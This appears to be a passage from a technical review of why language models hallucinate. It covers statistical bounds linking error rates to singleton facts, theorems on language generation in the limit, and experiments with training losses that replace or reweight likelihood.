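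| Total given to the eight seen birthdays | False output | Gap d | Floor from Theorem 1 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 19.9% | 0 | 19.7% | 1.18 | infinite |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 0.19 | 0.7% | 1.61 | infinite |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0.20 | none | infinite | 0.22 |

All three models have learned the same facts. The model in the middle row is wrong 1% of the time. Likelihood training would move it to the top row, lowering the forward KL by 0.43 nats but raising false output to 19.9%. The reverse KL favours the bottom row. The asymmetry between the two divergences matters here even if the network has unlimited capacity, because the sample limits the model.

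One difference between this argument and an actual training run is that the formula averages the loss over the source, while training averages it over a sample. On that sample, the model in the bottom row is the best possible fit, because it repeats only what it has seen. Its loss becomes infinite only on new text, when one of the other two people comes up. So the argument applies to models that predict new text well, which is what developers want from pretraining.

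The other gap is that a network has no single setting that raises or lowers the probabilities of exactly the texts above the cut-off. Kalai and colleagues assume that large models can come close to making this change. As evidence, they cite the GPT-4 base model, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, although Kalai and Vempala note that this kind of calibration differs from the one in their bound. The entropy rule that Zucchet and Linderman confirmed on OLMo 2 also comes from a rescaling argument, but in that case the network can make the change directly by scaling its last layer.

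### Why cleaner data and more abstentions do not help

A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error, which is consistent with the theorem. Suppose 5% of the training responses are abstentions. "I don't know" then has a probability of 1 under the model and 0.05 in the data, so d, the difference, is 0.95. The classifier rejects every other valid response, so twice its misclassification rate is also 0.95, which cancels d and leaves a floor of zero. Horokh and Rizzo also check a model that picks at random from all the valid statements. It makes no errors and classifies perfectly, so the theorem sets no floor on its error rate.

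Removing false statements from the training data would not lower the floor, because the theorem already assumes that there are none.

Adding abstentions to the training data does little to make a model's answers more reliable, because abstentions reflect what the writers did not know, which is unrelated to what the model failed to learn. A calibrated model copies their frequency. If the texts answer a certain kind of question nine times out of ten, the model will too, even when it never saw the answer. Suppose developers double a corpus by adding an equal number of abstentions at random. The singleton rate halves, because it is a share of all examples, and so does the rate of errors per question. But the model now declines half of the questions, so the share of wrong answers among those it attempts stays about the same. Abstentions would help if they matched the gaps in the model's knowledge,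 but developers would have to test the model first to find those gaps.

### The birthday bound in numbers

Theorem 3 applies the result to arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, which could equally well have been any of the possible answers, and the training text either gives it or abstains. With a probability of at least 99%, any algorithm that learns from N examples satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − d

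where s is the singleton rate, not counting abstentions, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know".

The proof that Kalai and colleagues give in the supplement starts from the fact that a model cannot depend on an answer its training data never give. The proof can therefore treat the correct answer as if it were picked at random after training. However the classifier labels the possible answers, its expected misclassification rate on such a question is one half. Doubling this rate over all such questions gives their total probability, the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. The term with √N allows for chance variation in the sampling.

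The article gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. When all the terms in the bound are included and d is set to zero, the minimum is below 20%.

| | N = 1 million | N = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Loss from 2/364 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Loss from the sampling term | 11.8 points | 1.5 points |
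| Floor on the error rate | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Error rate that a calibrated algorithm can achieve | 21.2% | 20.1% |

With a million examples, the sampling term removes more than half of the floor, and below about 330,000 it removes all of it. N counts question-response pairs, not words, so 100 million is a large number for birthday data. Any miscalibration is also subtracted, so a model with d = 0.05 would have a floor of 13.0% in the right-hand column.

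The last row comes from the second half of the theorem. Kalai and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm with d = 0 whose error rate, again with a probability of at least 99%, is no more than

s − s/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N

where |E| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. It memorises every answer in the training data. For a question without one, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise guesses uniformly. At N = 100 million the floor and the ceiling are only about two points apart, so for a calibrated model the singleton rate is close to the true answer and not just a safe minimum.

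The theorem also assumes that questions to the model come up in the same proportions as in the training text. Kalai and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher without this assumption. The rates could also be lower if users ask mainly about celebrities, whose birthdays appear many times, and so rarely ask about a birthday that appears only once.

### Changing how often facts appear

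Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by building training sets with different singleton rates. PNAS published the paper in February 2026 and listed Kalai and Vempala as its reviewers. Miao and Kearns took true facts about films from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each fact a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. By changing the shape of the distribution, they varied the singleton rate from near 0 to 100%.

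They then trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 of these statements and had each model generate 10,000 new ones. A statement counted as a hallucination if it was not in the full set of true facts. The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% when no facts were singletons to about 50% when all were.

That slope is half what perfect calibration would give. For the original bound to hold at the top end, miscalibration has to make up most of the difference, and Miao and Kearns found that it rose with the singleton rate. They do not treat the bound as an exact formula, because the coefficients varied a lot between models and datasets.

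They also changed the calibration while keeping the original facts fixed. In a bigram model, which is a table of counts, they added one extra count for every pair of items in a chosen subset of the training statements. Doing this for 312 of 5,000 statements halved hallucination in some cases. Doing it for all the statements had no effect, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

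The neural network experiments used 10,000 generated biographies, each with seven attributes, to fine-tune four transformer models. In one run on T5-Small, the training set had a singleton rate of 27.65%. Two-thirds of the way through training, 5% of the examples began to appear ten times as often. Hallucination in free writing then fell by about 40%. Errors on direct questions, such as when a named person was born, stayed near their level before the change, whereas they kept falling slowly in ordinary training.

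The result depended on the type of model. GPT-2 has the same general design as today's chatbots, while T5 uses separate networks to read the input and write the output. On two GPT-2 models, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, but repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%. Doing both had no benefit on any of the four models. Other settings reduced hallucination by up to 62%, using 2.5 times the usual computation. However, the GPT-2 results suggest that the reduction in a modern chatbot could be much smaller, or that hallucination could increase.

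This experiment helps separate the candidate causes because the models still minimised cross-entropy, and only the frequencies in the data changed. A model can fit the altered data well and be miscalibrated only with respect to the original source. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times also lowers the singleton rate of the altered data by about a third, from 27.65% to about 18%. Hallucination fell by a similar proportion, 40%, though the match may be a coincidence, since the repetition covered only the last part of training.

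Miao and Kearns attribute the improvement to the model becoming more certain of the repeated facts and so generating uncertain guesses less often. This raises precision, since a model that keeps repeating a few biographies will write fewer false ones, but it probably reduces coverage. They warn that models could become biased towards the repeated facts. They also point out that developers usually remove duplicates from training data, which by this reasoning would increase hallucination about rare facts.

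### Errors that the singleton rate does not explain

Invented references are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, but the singleton argument does not predict them. Authors publicise their work, so even an uncited paper usually appears in several places, such as a CV, an institutional page and several indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent references. They suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a network has to store an enormous amount besides titles. If so, looking references up in a database would help, even one built entirely from the training data.

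Theorem 1 still holds for references. A network that stores titles badly also classifies them badly, so its misclassification rate is high. But that rate cannot be estimated from counts over the training data, so the theorem does little more than restate generation errors as classification errors.

Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, according to OpenAI's preprint of the *Nature* article. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters are not separate inputs. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as OpenAI's researchers assume, the data cannot explain DeepSeek-V3's errors.

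Theorem 4 covers errors from poor models when each question has exactly one valid answer among at least C choices:

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × the lowest misclassification rate that any model of that type can reach

This formula has no term for the calibration gap, so training a model differently cannot avoid the error. The article's example is a trigram model, which sees only the previous two words. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model gives the same answer to both and is wrong half the time. The formula gives the same error rate, 2 × ½ × ½ = ½. Fixing this requires a better model rather than a new loss or more data.

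The assumption about wording is harder to assess. Theorem 3 assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, which is reasonable for a date in a fixed format but not for ordinary prose. Kalai and colleagues expect more wordings to produce more hallucination, but the theorem does not cover that case. Kalai and Vempala define calibration over facts instead of strings, so their bound allows any number of wordings, but they acknowledge that this kind of calibration may be impossible to measure in practice. The likelihood loss is computed on strings, and calibration over strings doesn't guarantee calibration over facts. For example, a trigram model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and still write mostly gibberish.

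### Objections and replies

In OpenAI's preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, contrary to what some researchers and journalists have concluded. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text. The bound therefore applies to base models. Reinforcement learning made GPT-4 less calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and once the miscalibration d is large, the bound sets no minimum error rate for the finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues blame the errors that survive post-training mainly on how developers grade answers.

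Kalai and Vempala argue that a model that learned whole documents at once would face the same bound as one that predicts a token at a time, because fitting tokens and fitting whole documents are the same task. This is their reply to the objection that errors come from token-by-token prediction, which can lead a model to begin a sentence it cannot truthfully finish, as in the earlier PGGB example. Kalai and Vempala concede that computational limits could still make token-by-token writing worse for real transformers.

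Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration matters at all. They keep Kalai and Vempala's assumptions but drop the requirement that the model be calibrated, and find that nearly all the probability it gives to statements outside its training data must fall on false ones. If there are 364 false statements for every true one, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 97% of that probability falls on false statements. A badly calibrated model can avoid these errors only by generating little or nothing new.

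The likelihood loss determines how much probability a model gives to unseen statements, but it does not make those statements false. A model that predicts new text well has to reserve some probability for facts it has not seen. Another objective that reserved the same amount would produce about the same number of errors. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on whether statements are true could break the link between this reserved probability and errors, since a model could then keep the new statements that turn out to be correct.

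Their experiment is only weak evidence about real language models. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of output that was new closely tracked the share that judges rejected. The judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether anything in it was true.

The most questionable assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that it may fail for facts with a mild pattern, such as the lunches of someone who eats at the same place most days. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that the assumption would also make scientific discovery practically impossible, because a discovery is a true statement absent from the training data. They add a set of plausible candidate statements, each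 with a moderate chance of being true. If that chance is one half, a model produces one discovery for every false candidate.

They then trained models to propose chemical formulas with particular properties and DNA sequence changes with particular effects, and tested them on results from after the models' knowledge cut-offs. Models whose training sets had more singletons consistently made more correct discoveries. The link weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. Repeating examples to suppress false statements in these fields could therefore also suppress some true new ones.

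## Whether any learner can be both varied and free of errors

The singleton bound applies to models that predict new text well. Theorists have also studied what any procedure could learn from true examples alone, without reference to a loss and often without probabilities. If no procedure can produce everything valid and nothing invalid, part of the problem lies in the data, and changing the loss will not remove that part.

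### A game with valid examples only

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) set the problem up as a game. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, and it can stand for all the true statements in one possible world. The learner has a list of candidate languages and can check whether a given string belongs to any of them. An adversary secretly picks a target language from the list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, but must eventually reveal every string. After each one, the learner has to write a string from the target that the adversary has not shown. The learner succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes. It has unlimited computing power, but nobody tells it whether its strings are right.

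*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) uses a simple collection of languages whose strings are the integers. One language contains every integer, and each of the others contains a starting integer and everything above it. Suppose the adversary has shown 4, −3 and 10. The target might start at −3 or at −50, or it might contain every integer. In every case 11 is valid, so a learner that always adds one to the largest number it has seen never makes an error. But it will never generate −4, even if the target contains it.

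Identifying the target is harder than producing examples from it. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that no procedure can always identify the target from valid examples, even for quite simple collections. Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which collections allow identification, and the whole-number collection is not one of them.

### Valid output is always possible

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can succeed for every countable collection of languages, meaning one that can be arranged in a numbered list. This covers any set of languages that computer programs can define, since every program is a finite text.

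The obvious method, writing from the first language on the list that fits all the examples, can overgenerate forever. If that language contains the whole target plus some other strings, no example will ever contradict it, because valid examples can only show that a guess is missing strings.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method therefore favors smaller languages. At step t, it takes the first t languages on the list and discards any that lacks one of the examples. It then marks each remaining language that is contained in every remaining language before it on the list. The marked languages are nested, and the learner generates from the last one, which is the smallest.

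The target eventually gets a permanent mark, because any earlier language that does not contain the whole target lacks at least one of the target's strings, and the adversary must reveal that string at some point. From then on, the smallest marked language is either the target or a subset of it, so everything the learner writes is valid.

To avoid errors, the learner gives up breadth. It may keep moving to smaller languages and end up generating only a small part of the target language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the early phase to hallucination and the later one to mode collapse, in which an image generator produces only a few kinds of picture.

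### Why full breadth fails

Charikar and Pabbaraju used the whole-number collection to show that the sacrifice is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose a learner could always reach a point after which it makes only finitely many errors and, if left to run, eventually covers the whole target. The adversary begins with 0, 1, 2 and so on. The target might start at 0, so the learner must at some point adopt a plan that includes only finitely many negative numbers. The adversary then shows −1 and counts upwards again. Now the target might start at −1, so the learner must adopt a plan that includes only finitely many numbers below −1. The adversary then shows −2, and the process continues forever.

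Every integer eventually appears, so the target is the full set of integers. Yet the learner has kept returning to plans that leave out nearly all the negative ones. The argument shows that any algorithm fails, even a randomized one that only has to succeed more than half the time.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved a similar result for a large class of models and collections, with random training examples in place of an adversary. They require that, as the training set grows, the probability that the model can produce every unseen valid string and nothing else approaches 1. No model in their class can meet this requirement if the target is impossible to identify. The class contains every model for which a program can determine whether the model could ever produce a given string. That includes all models that write one token at a time,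 even if they call other software.

In outline, the proof shows that a successful model could be used to identify the target. If a model can write exactly the valid strings, then checking whether it can write a string also checks whether the string is valid. A program could use these checks to go down the list of candidates, reject each one that disagrees with the model, and settle on the target. Since nothing can identify the target in these collections, no such model exists.

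Kalavasis and colleagues relate breadth to a finite forward KL divergence and validity to a finite reverse KL divergence. A softmax model can produce any string, so it always has full breadth and never has validity. A model that errs once in a trillion outputs fails the validity requirement just as one that errs half the time does, so the theorem doesn't establish how large the error rate must be.

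Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, later removed the restriction on the type of model. They also let the learner miss finitely many valid strings. This helps with some collections of languages, but not with the regular languages, which are far simpler than any human language.

Partial breadth is easier to achieve. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) describe their earlier proof that a learner can stop making errors and still cover half of the target for every countable collection. They measure coverage along a fixed ranking of the strings. Half is the best possible guarantee because strings that the adversary shows first don't count toward the learner's coverage. If the learner could write three strings for every example, the benchmark would rise to three quarters.

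A good average can still leave gaps, however. Kleinberg and Wei also place the strings along a line or in space and require coverage in every large region. For some collections, the best coverage that can be guaranteed by this measure is zero, so a model could write about most things and still omit a whole topic.

### What negative examples change

In the whole-number collection, one labelled error can be enough to identify the target. If −5 is valid and −6 is not, the target starts at −5. Kalavasis and colleagues build on a result of Gold's to show that a learner can achieve both breadth and validity for every countable collection if it also sees invalid strings labelled as invalid.

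In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) found the same divide for hallucination detectors. A detector trained on correct statements alone can succeed only where the target is identifiable, but one trained on statements labelled true or false can succeed for every countable collection.

Both groups see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. But the proofs assume that every possible string eventually receives a correct label, whereas human raters label only a tiny fraction of strings and may not know the answers. Labels also help less with arbitrary facts. Learning that −6 is invalid rules out every number below it, but learning that one date is not somebody's birthday leaves 364 others.

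### Allowing errors at a controlled rate

Real models never stop making mistakes, so two papers from 2026 allow infinitely many errors and limit how often they occur.

Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, define precision as the long-run share of outputs that are valid, and recall as the share of the ranked target that the learner ever outputs. Their learner mostly uses a safe method of the kind described above. At increasingly rare steps, such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it instead outputs the next unused entry in a list of all possible strings, valid or not. On this schedule, the first million steps include only 19 such trials, about 0.002% of the output, so precision still approaches 1.

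The trials help if the adversary permanently withholds much of the target, which the original game does not allow. If it reveals a steady 10%, the best general guarantee for a learner that must eventually stop making errors is 5% recall. With trials, the guarantee is 90%. If it reveals 80%, the older method guarantees 40% and the trials only 27%, because they take up turns that the older method could have used. If the adversary reveals everything, the limit on guaranteed recall is still 50%. But if the learner may also copy revealed strings in some fixed share of its outputs, however small, both precision and recall can reach 100%.

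This does not contradict the impossibility results, because a string counts towards recall if the learner writes it even once in an infinite run. By this measure, a chatbot that occasionally stated a random birthday would eventually state every true one. On the doubling schedule, the hundredth trial comes at step 2¹⁰⁰. The learner also guesses blindly and never finds out which trials were right.

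*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves that a learner can handle more collections if it is allowed to keep making errors. Some collections require infinitely many errors, although the share of steps with an error can approach zero. For any error rate above zero, there is a collection for which that rate is the lowest possible. For at least one collection, an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever writing a valid string.

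All of these collections are uncountable, meaning that their languages cannot be listed one by one, even in an endless list. For countable collections, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method makes only finitely many errors. Arbitrary facts can produce uncountable collections. For example, if each person on an endless list could have any birthday, there are uncountably many possible worlds.

Panigrahi and colleagues also found that allowing more errors does not always let a learner cover more of the target. In one of their collections, a learner can cover a vanishing share of the target with finitely many errors, and no higher error rate increases that share.

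### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Other impossibility proofs concern the limits of computation. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) responds to a 2024 theorem by Xu and colleagues, which people have cited as evidence that hallucinations cannot be eliminated. In this setting, a model is a program that maps each question to an answer, and each question has a set of acceptable answers. Suzuki and colleagues prove a stronger version of the theorem, in which a single assignment of acceptable answers to questions makes every program wrong on infinitely many questions.

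To see how this can happen, suppose we number all the programs and all the questions. For question n, we count the answers of the first n programs as unacceptable and all other answers as acceptable. Program 21 is then wrong on question 21 and every later one, though it may be right on the first 20.

How much this matters depends on how often people ask the later questions. If question n comes up with probability (1/2)ⁿ, a program that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the others fails about once in a million uses. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a training algorithm can make the error probability arbitrarily low, whatever the acceptable answers are. They assume every training answer is correct and the training questions follow the same distribution as the users' questions.

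Suzuki and colleagues' algorithm memorizes every question and answer in the training data and returns an empty string for anything else. The number of examples the proof requires grows exponentially with the length of the questions. For questions of up to 20 characters from an alphabet of 27 symbols, it is more than 10³⁰, and in the worst case no algorithm can succeed with many fewer. They use the method, which they do not recommend, to argue that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm rather than a logical limit.

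That argument refutes the claim that computability makes frequent hallucination unavoidable, but it does not affect the singleton bound. The memorizer succeeds because its training set is so large that almost no question is new. If many facts appeared only once, it would often return an empty string, which in practice means abstaining.

### What a different loss could do

A training loss is a rule for choosing a model from data, so limits that hold for every learner also hold for every loss. Suppose the examples in the whole-number collection run from −3 upwards. They fit a target that starts at −3, one that starts at −4 and one that has no lowest number. A loss that mainly penalises missing valid numbers will favour a model that gives −4 some probability, while a loss that mainly penalises invalid numbers will favour a model that gives no probability to numbers below −3. Neither loss can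 determine whether −4 is valid, because that information has to come from labelled errors, an outside source or a correct assumption about how the data continue.

If the positive examples stay the same, a new loss may make a model's outputs more valid but less varied, and it cannot supply the missing facts. This counts against treating likelihood as the whole explanation of overgeneration. Likelihood may still contribute, because the theorems describe the best that any learner can guarantee, and real models may do worse, as model A did in the four-output example. A better loss could make such a model more accurate without making it less varied.

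## Experiments that replace or reweight the likelihood loss

The most direct test of the likelihood explanation is to train the same model on the same data with a different loss, then count the unsupported statements. Researchers have tried other losses for about a decade, often because text sampled from likelihood-trained models rambled or repeated itself. They mostly measured repetition, overlap with a reference text, human preference or entropy. A model can improve on all four while hallucinating as often as before, but few researchers counted false statements.

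### Penalising listed tokens

The forward KL has no term for outputs that never occur in the data. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), adds one for tokens on a list. As *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023) sets it out, the loss at each position becomes

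loss = −ln q(correct token) − α Σ ln [1 − q(c)]

The sum runs over the tokens c that the model should avoid, and α sets the weight of the penalty. A token with probability 0.01 adds 0.01 to the sum, and one with probability 0.9 adds 2.3.

Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop repetition, so their list of penalized tokens held those already in the text, except the correct next token. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) also describes a sequence-level version, in which the model writes a continuation and the penalty falls on every token in a repeated phrase. Both penalties apply whether or not the text is true.

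*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) studies a problem closer to hallucination. The researchers applied the penalty to dialogue replies that a dataset had labelled as contradictory, and the models became measurably more consistent. But the labels gave the models information that likelihood training on the correct replies alone would not have provided. In the theory of language generation, labelled errors can make an impossible task possible, so this improvement does not show that likelihood training was misusing the original data.

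### Dropping the examples that fit worst

In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a training dataset that pairs news text with headlines, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text. One headline put a Microsoft software release on a Thursday, although the text gave no day. A likelihood-trained model had an average loss of 34.3 on headlines with unsupported facts and 20.5 on the others. They argued that the likelihood loss forces the model to learn to invent days of the week because the loss is so high when the model gives a real example a low probability.

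Their remedy, loss truncation, sets the loss of the worst-fitting examples to zero:

loss = −ln q(headline | text) if this is below a threshold, otherwise 0

Training starts with the ordinary loss on all examples. The program then keeps a running record of recent losses and sets the threshold so that a fraction c of the examples have losses above it. Kang and Hashimoto used c = 0.6 on Gigaword. Their network was an LSTM, which is an older design and was much smaller than today's language models.

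For headlines sampled directly from the model, a quality score based on human judgement rose from 0.58 to 0.70, while a diversity score fell from 0.98 to 0.88. A further decoding step, added for factual accuracy, drew many headlines and picked one at random from the most probable tenth. Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information the article contained. The model with this step averaged 3.79, against 3.51 for the likelihood-trained model with beam search and 2.96 for the same model with plain sampling. The human headlines scored only 3.63 because many contained facts from outside the article.

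Kang and Hashimoto did not rate the loss-truncated model without the extra decoding step, or the likelihood-trained model with it. The gain in factual accuracy could therefore come from the loss, the decoding or both.

Truncation also filters the data. The remaining examples still have the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so the result fits the view that bad headlines cause invented facts at least as well as the view that likelihood training does. The filter is crude, because if 35% of headlines need outside facts and training drops 60%, it must discard at least 38% of the sound ones. The method's theoretical guarantee is also uninformative at this setting, because it bounds the square of the total variation distance by a sum that includes 2c + c², which is 1.56 when the dropped fraction c is 0.6, and the distance can never exceed 1.

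### Scoring the model's own output

Minimum risk training lets the model write several candidate translations and penalises the bad ones. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes it as minimising the expected mismatch with a human translation y:

risk = Σ q(candidate | source) × mismatch(candidate, y)

The mismatch is usually measured as negative BLEU, a score for overlapping words and phrases. The model can lower the risk by giving less probability to a candidate that is fluent but unrelated to the source.

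Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, compared minimum risk training with standard training on three datasets. Minimum risk training reduced hallucination when the test sentences came from a different field than the training sentences. This is one of the few early experiments to examine hallucination itself.

They attribute the improvement to exposure bias, the mismatch between the human-written prefixes a model sees in training and the prefixes it generates in use. In their account, a model trained only to continue correct text relies too much on what it has just written and too little on the source sentence. Arora (2024), in *Beyond Maximum-Likelihood Training*, found that in open-ended text, accumulated error grew with the square of the length, and exposure bias added more than 70% to the errors under greedy decoding.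 The study measured errors in predicting text and did not count false statements.

Wang and Sennrich's result is evidence against likelihood training on human prefixes, but the reason may not be that the likelihood loss penalizes missing good outputs more than giving probability to bad ones. Minimum risk training also replaces human prefixes with the model's own, scores whole sentences instead of tokens, and uses BLEU as an external measure of quality. Wang and Sennrich attribute hallucination only partly to exposure bias.

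### Weighting tokens by the model's confidence

Sampling from the model during training is slow and can fail badly. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, point out that a model may get stuck writing gibberish that earns no reward and so gives it nothing to learn from. Their method, GOLD, and two later ones avoid this by training only on the original examples, with a weight on each token:

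loss = −Σ w × ln q(correct token)

The weight w depends on the probability q that the model currently gives the token. Likelihood training sets every weight to 1. The table sets the adjustable constants to 0.1 for illustration.

| Loss | Weight w | q = 0.5 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GOLD, simplified | √q | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| TaiLr, γ = 0.1 | q / (γ + (1 − γ)q) | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
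| MixCE, η = 0.1 | η + (1 − η)q | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

All three give less weight to real tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The square-root form in the table is from Verine and colleagues. Pang and He's original weight is q itself multiplied by a reward, which in two of their three versions comes from a copy of the model trained with the likelihood loss.

*Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) introduces TaiLr, a training objective based on total variation distance. Under the forward KL, the gradient with respect to q, the probability the model gives a training example, is proportional to 1/q, so an example at one in a million gets a gradient a thousand times larger than an example at one in a thousand. Under total variation, the size of the gradient depends on the example's true probability, and the gradient is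 zero once q exceeds that probability. The true probabilities are unknown, so TaiLr uses an approximation.

Zhang and colleagues designed MixCE as a mixture of the forward cross-entropy and its reverse:

−η × (average of ln q over the data) − (1 − η) × (average of ln p over the model's output)

The second average would penalise bad output directly, but computing it requires p. The paper therefore replaces ln p with p, samples from the model with samples from the data, and a product of token probabilities with separate weights for each token. These changes give the formula in the table. Like GOLD and TaiLr, it has no term for wrong outputs. It can reduce leakage only indirectly, because the model is pushed less to cover unlikely examples. These losses are therefore weak tests of what would happen if leakage were heavily penalised.

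Pang and He tested GOLD on writing questions about a passage, two summarisation datasets and German–English translation. It beat likelihood training on the standard overlap scores in all four. In 200 comparisons on one of the summarisation datasets, crowd workers chose GOLD's summary 37.5% of the time and the likelihood-trained model's 24.5%, with the rest tied. The workers judged closeness to a reference summary without seeing the article, so a summary that repeated an invented fact from the reference would have done well. The paper covers hallucination only through examples, such as the question "what was the name of the aid of george washington university?", which the likelihood-trained model wrote about a passage on George Washington's service as an aide.

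Ji and colleagues report that training with TaiLr produced better translations, summaries and long texts. In a synthetic test where they knew the true distribution, it also reduced the probability the model gave to corrupted text. Zhang and colleagues also began with synthetic data, generated by a bigram model in which they had made 10%, 50% or 90% of the transitions impossible. Because they knew p, they could train on the exact mixture, which recovered the true model better than likelihood did. The approximate version did worse than the exact one but still generally better than likelihood. This is good evidence for the asymmetry in a small model, but an impossible word pair is very different from a factual error such as a false birthday.

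### How much of the gain is sharpening

A weight that grows with q makes probable tokens more probable, which a user can also do after training by lowering the temperature. Decoding at temperature t raises every token probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to 1. At t = 0.5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06.

If the model is flexible enough to reach the optimum, training with the simplified GOLD loss is equivalent to lowering the temperature of a likelihood-trained model. At the optimum, p√q must be proportional to q for every token, where p is the data distribution and q is the model's, so q is proportional to p². A perfect likelihood-trained model has the same distribution at a temperature of 0.5. Verine and colleagues show that TaiLr's optimum also differs from the data distribution, giving common tokens more probability and rare ones less. As with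 the two KL divergences, a new loss can do more than a temperature change only if the model does not fit perfectly.

Greedy decoding can separate the effects, since sharpening leaves the most probable token unchanged. On question generation, Pang and He's two models differed by 5.3 BLEU points (15.4 against 10.1) when they sampled from the 20 most probable tokens, but by only 1.9 points under greedy decoding. On summarization, the gap on a similar score shrank from 5.3 points to 1.1. When sharpening could no longer help, GOLD therefore kept just over a third of its advantage on question generation and about a fifth on summarization.

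Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-2 models on three kinds of English text. When the models sampled from their full distributions, people preferred the text from the model trained with MixCE to the text from the one trained on likelihood alone. But with carefully tuned top-p sampling, which cuts off the least probable tokens, the likelihood-trained model wrote text of similar quality. The MixCE model needed a milder cut-off, which suggests that it gave less probability to poor tokens.

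### Training for more coverage

Verine and colleagues tested these losses for precision and coverage. They proved that truncation maximises precision while giving up a fixed share of coverage, and argued that GOLD and TaiLr also favour precision. They built a counterpart to each that favours coverage. The first reverses truncation by training on the examples that the model fits worst. The second, c-Div, weights each token by q^(1−α), where q is the probability the model gives it. Setting α = 0.5 gives the simplified GOLD loss. With α = 1.4, a real token with a probability of 0.01 gets 6.3 times the weight it has under likelihood. The third, λ-PR, modifies TaiLr so that tokens the model already predicts well no longer contribute to the loss.

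They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on prompts and the stories people had written for them. Precision here is the share of generated stories that resemble human ones, and coverage is the share of human stories that the generated ones resemble.

| Loss | Favours | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | – | 81.4% | 8.9% |
| Truncation | precision | 85.5% | 8.9% |
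| TaiLr | precision | 83.9% | 9.3% |
| GOLD | precision | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| Reversed truncation | coverage | 85.5% | 9.3% |
| c-Div, α = 1.4 | coverage | 54.2% | 11.9% |
| λ-PR | coverage | 81.3% | 12.6% |

GOLD's precision is nearly perfect because the model hardly varies its output. Some losses beat likelihood on one measure while lowering the other little or not at all, so likelihood did not give the best available trade-off. But truncation and its reverse discard opposite ends of the data, and both raised precision by 4.1 points, so it is hard to attribute the gain to the theory. Likelihood also had the best score on MAUVE, a measure of overall similarity to human text.

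On short Python problems, c-Div lowered OLMo-1B's precision from 42.0% to 30.1% and raised its coverage from 36.6% to 46.1%. Precision here is the share of programs that pass the tests, and coverage is the extra share of problems the model solves when it has many attempts. In a third task, small models wrote products of two-digit numbers modulo 97, and an imprecise output was a false equation. Truncation, GOLD and TaiLr reduced the false equations, and the new losses increased coverage.

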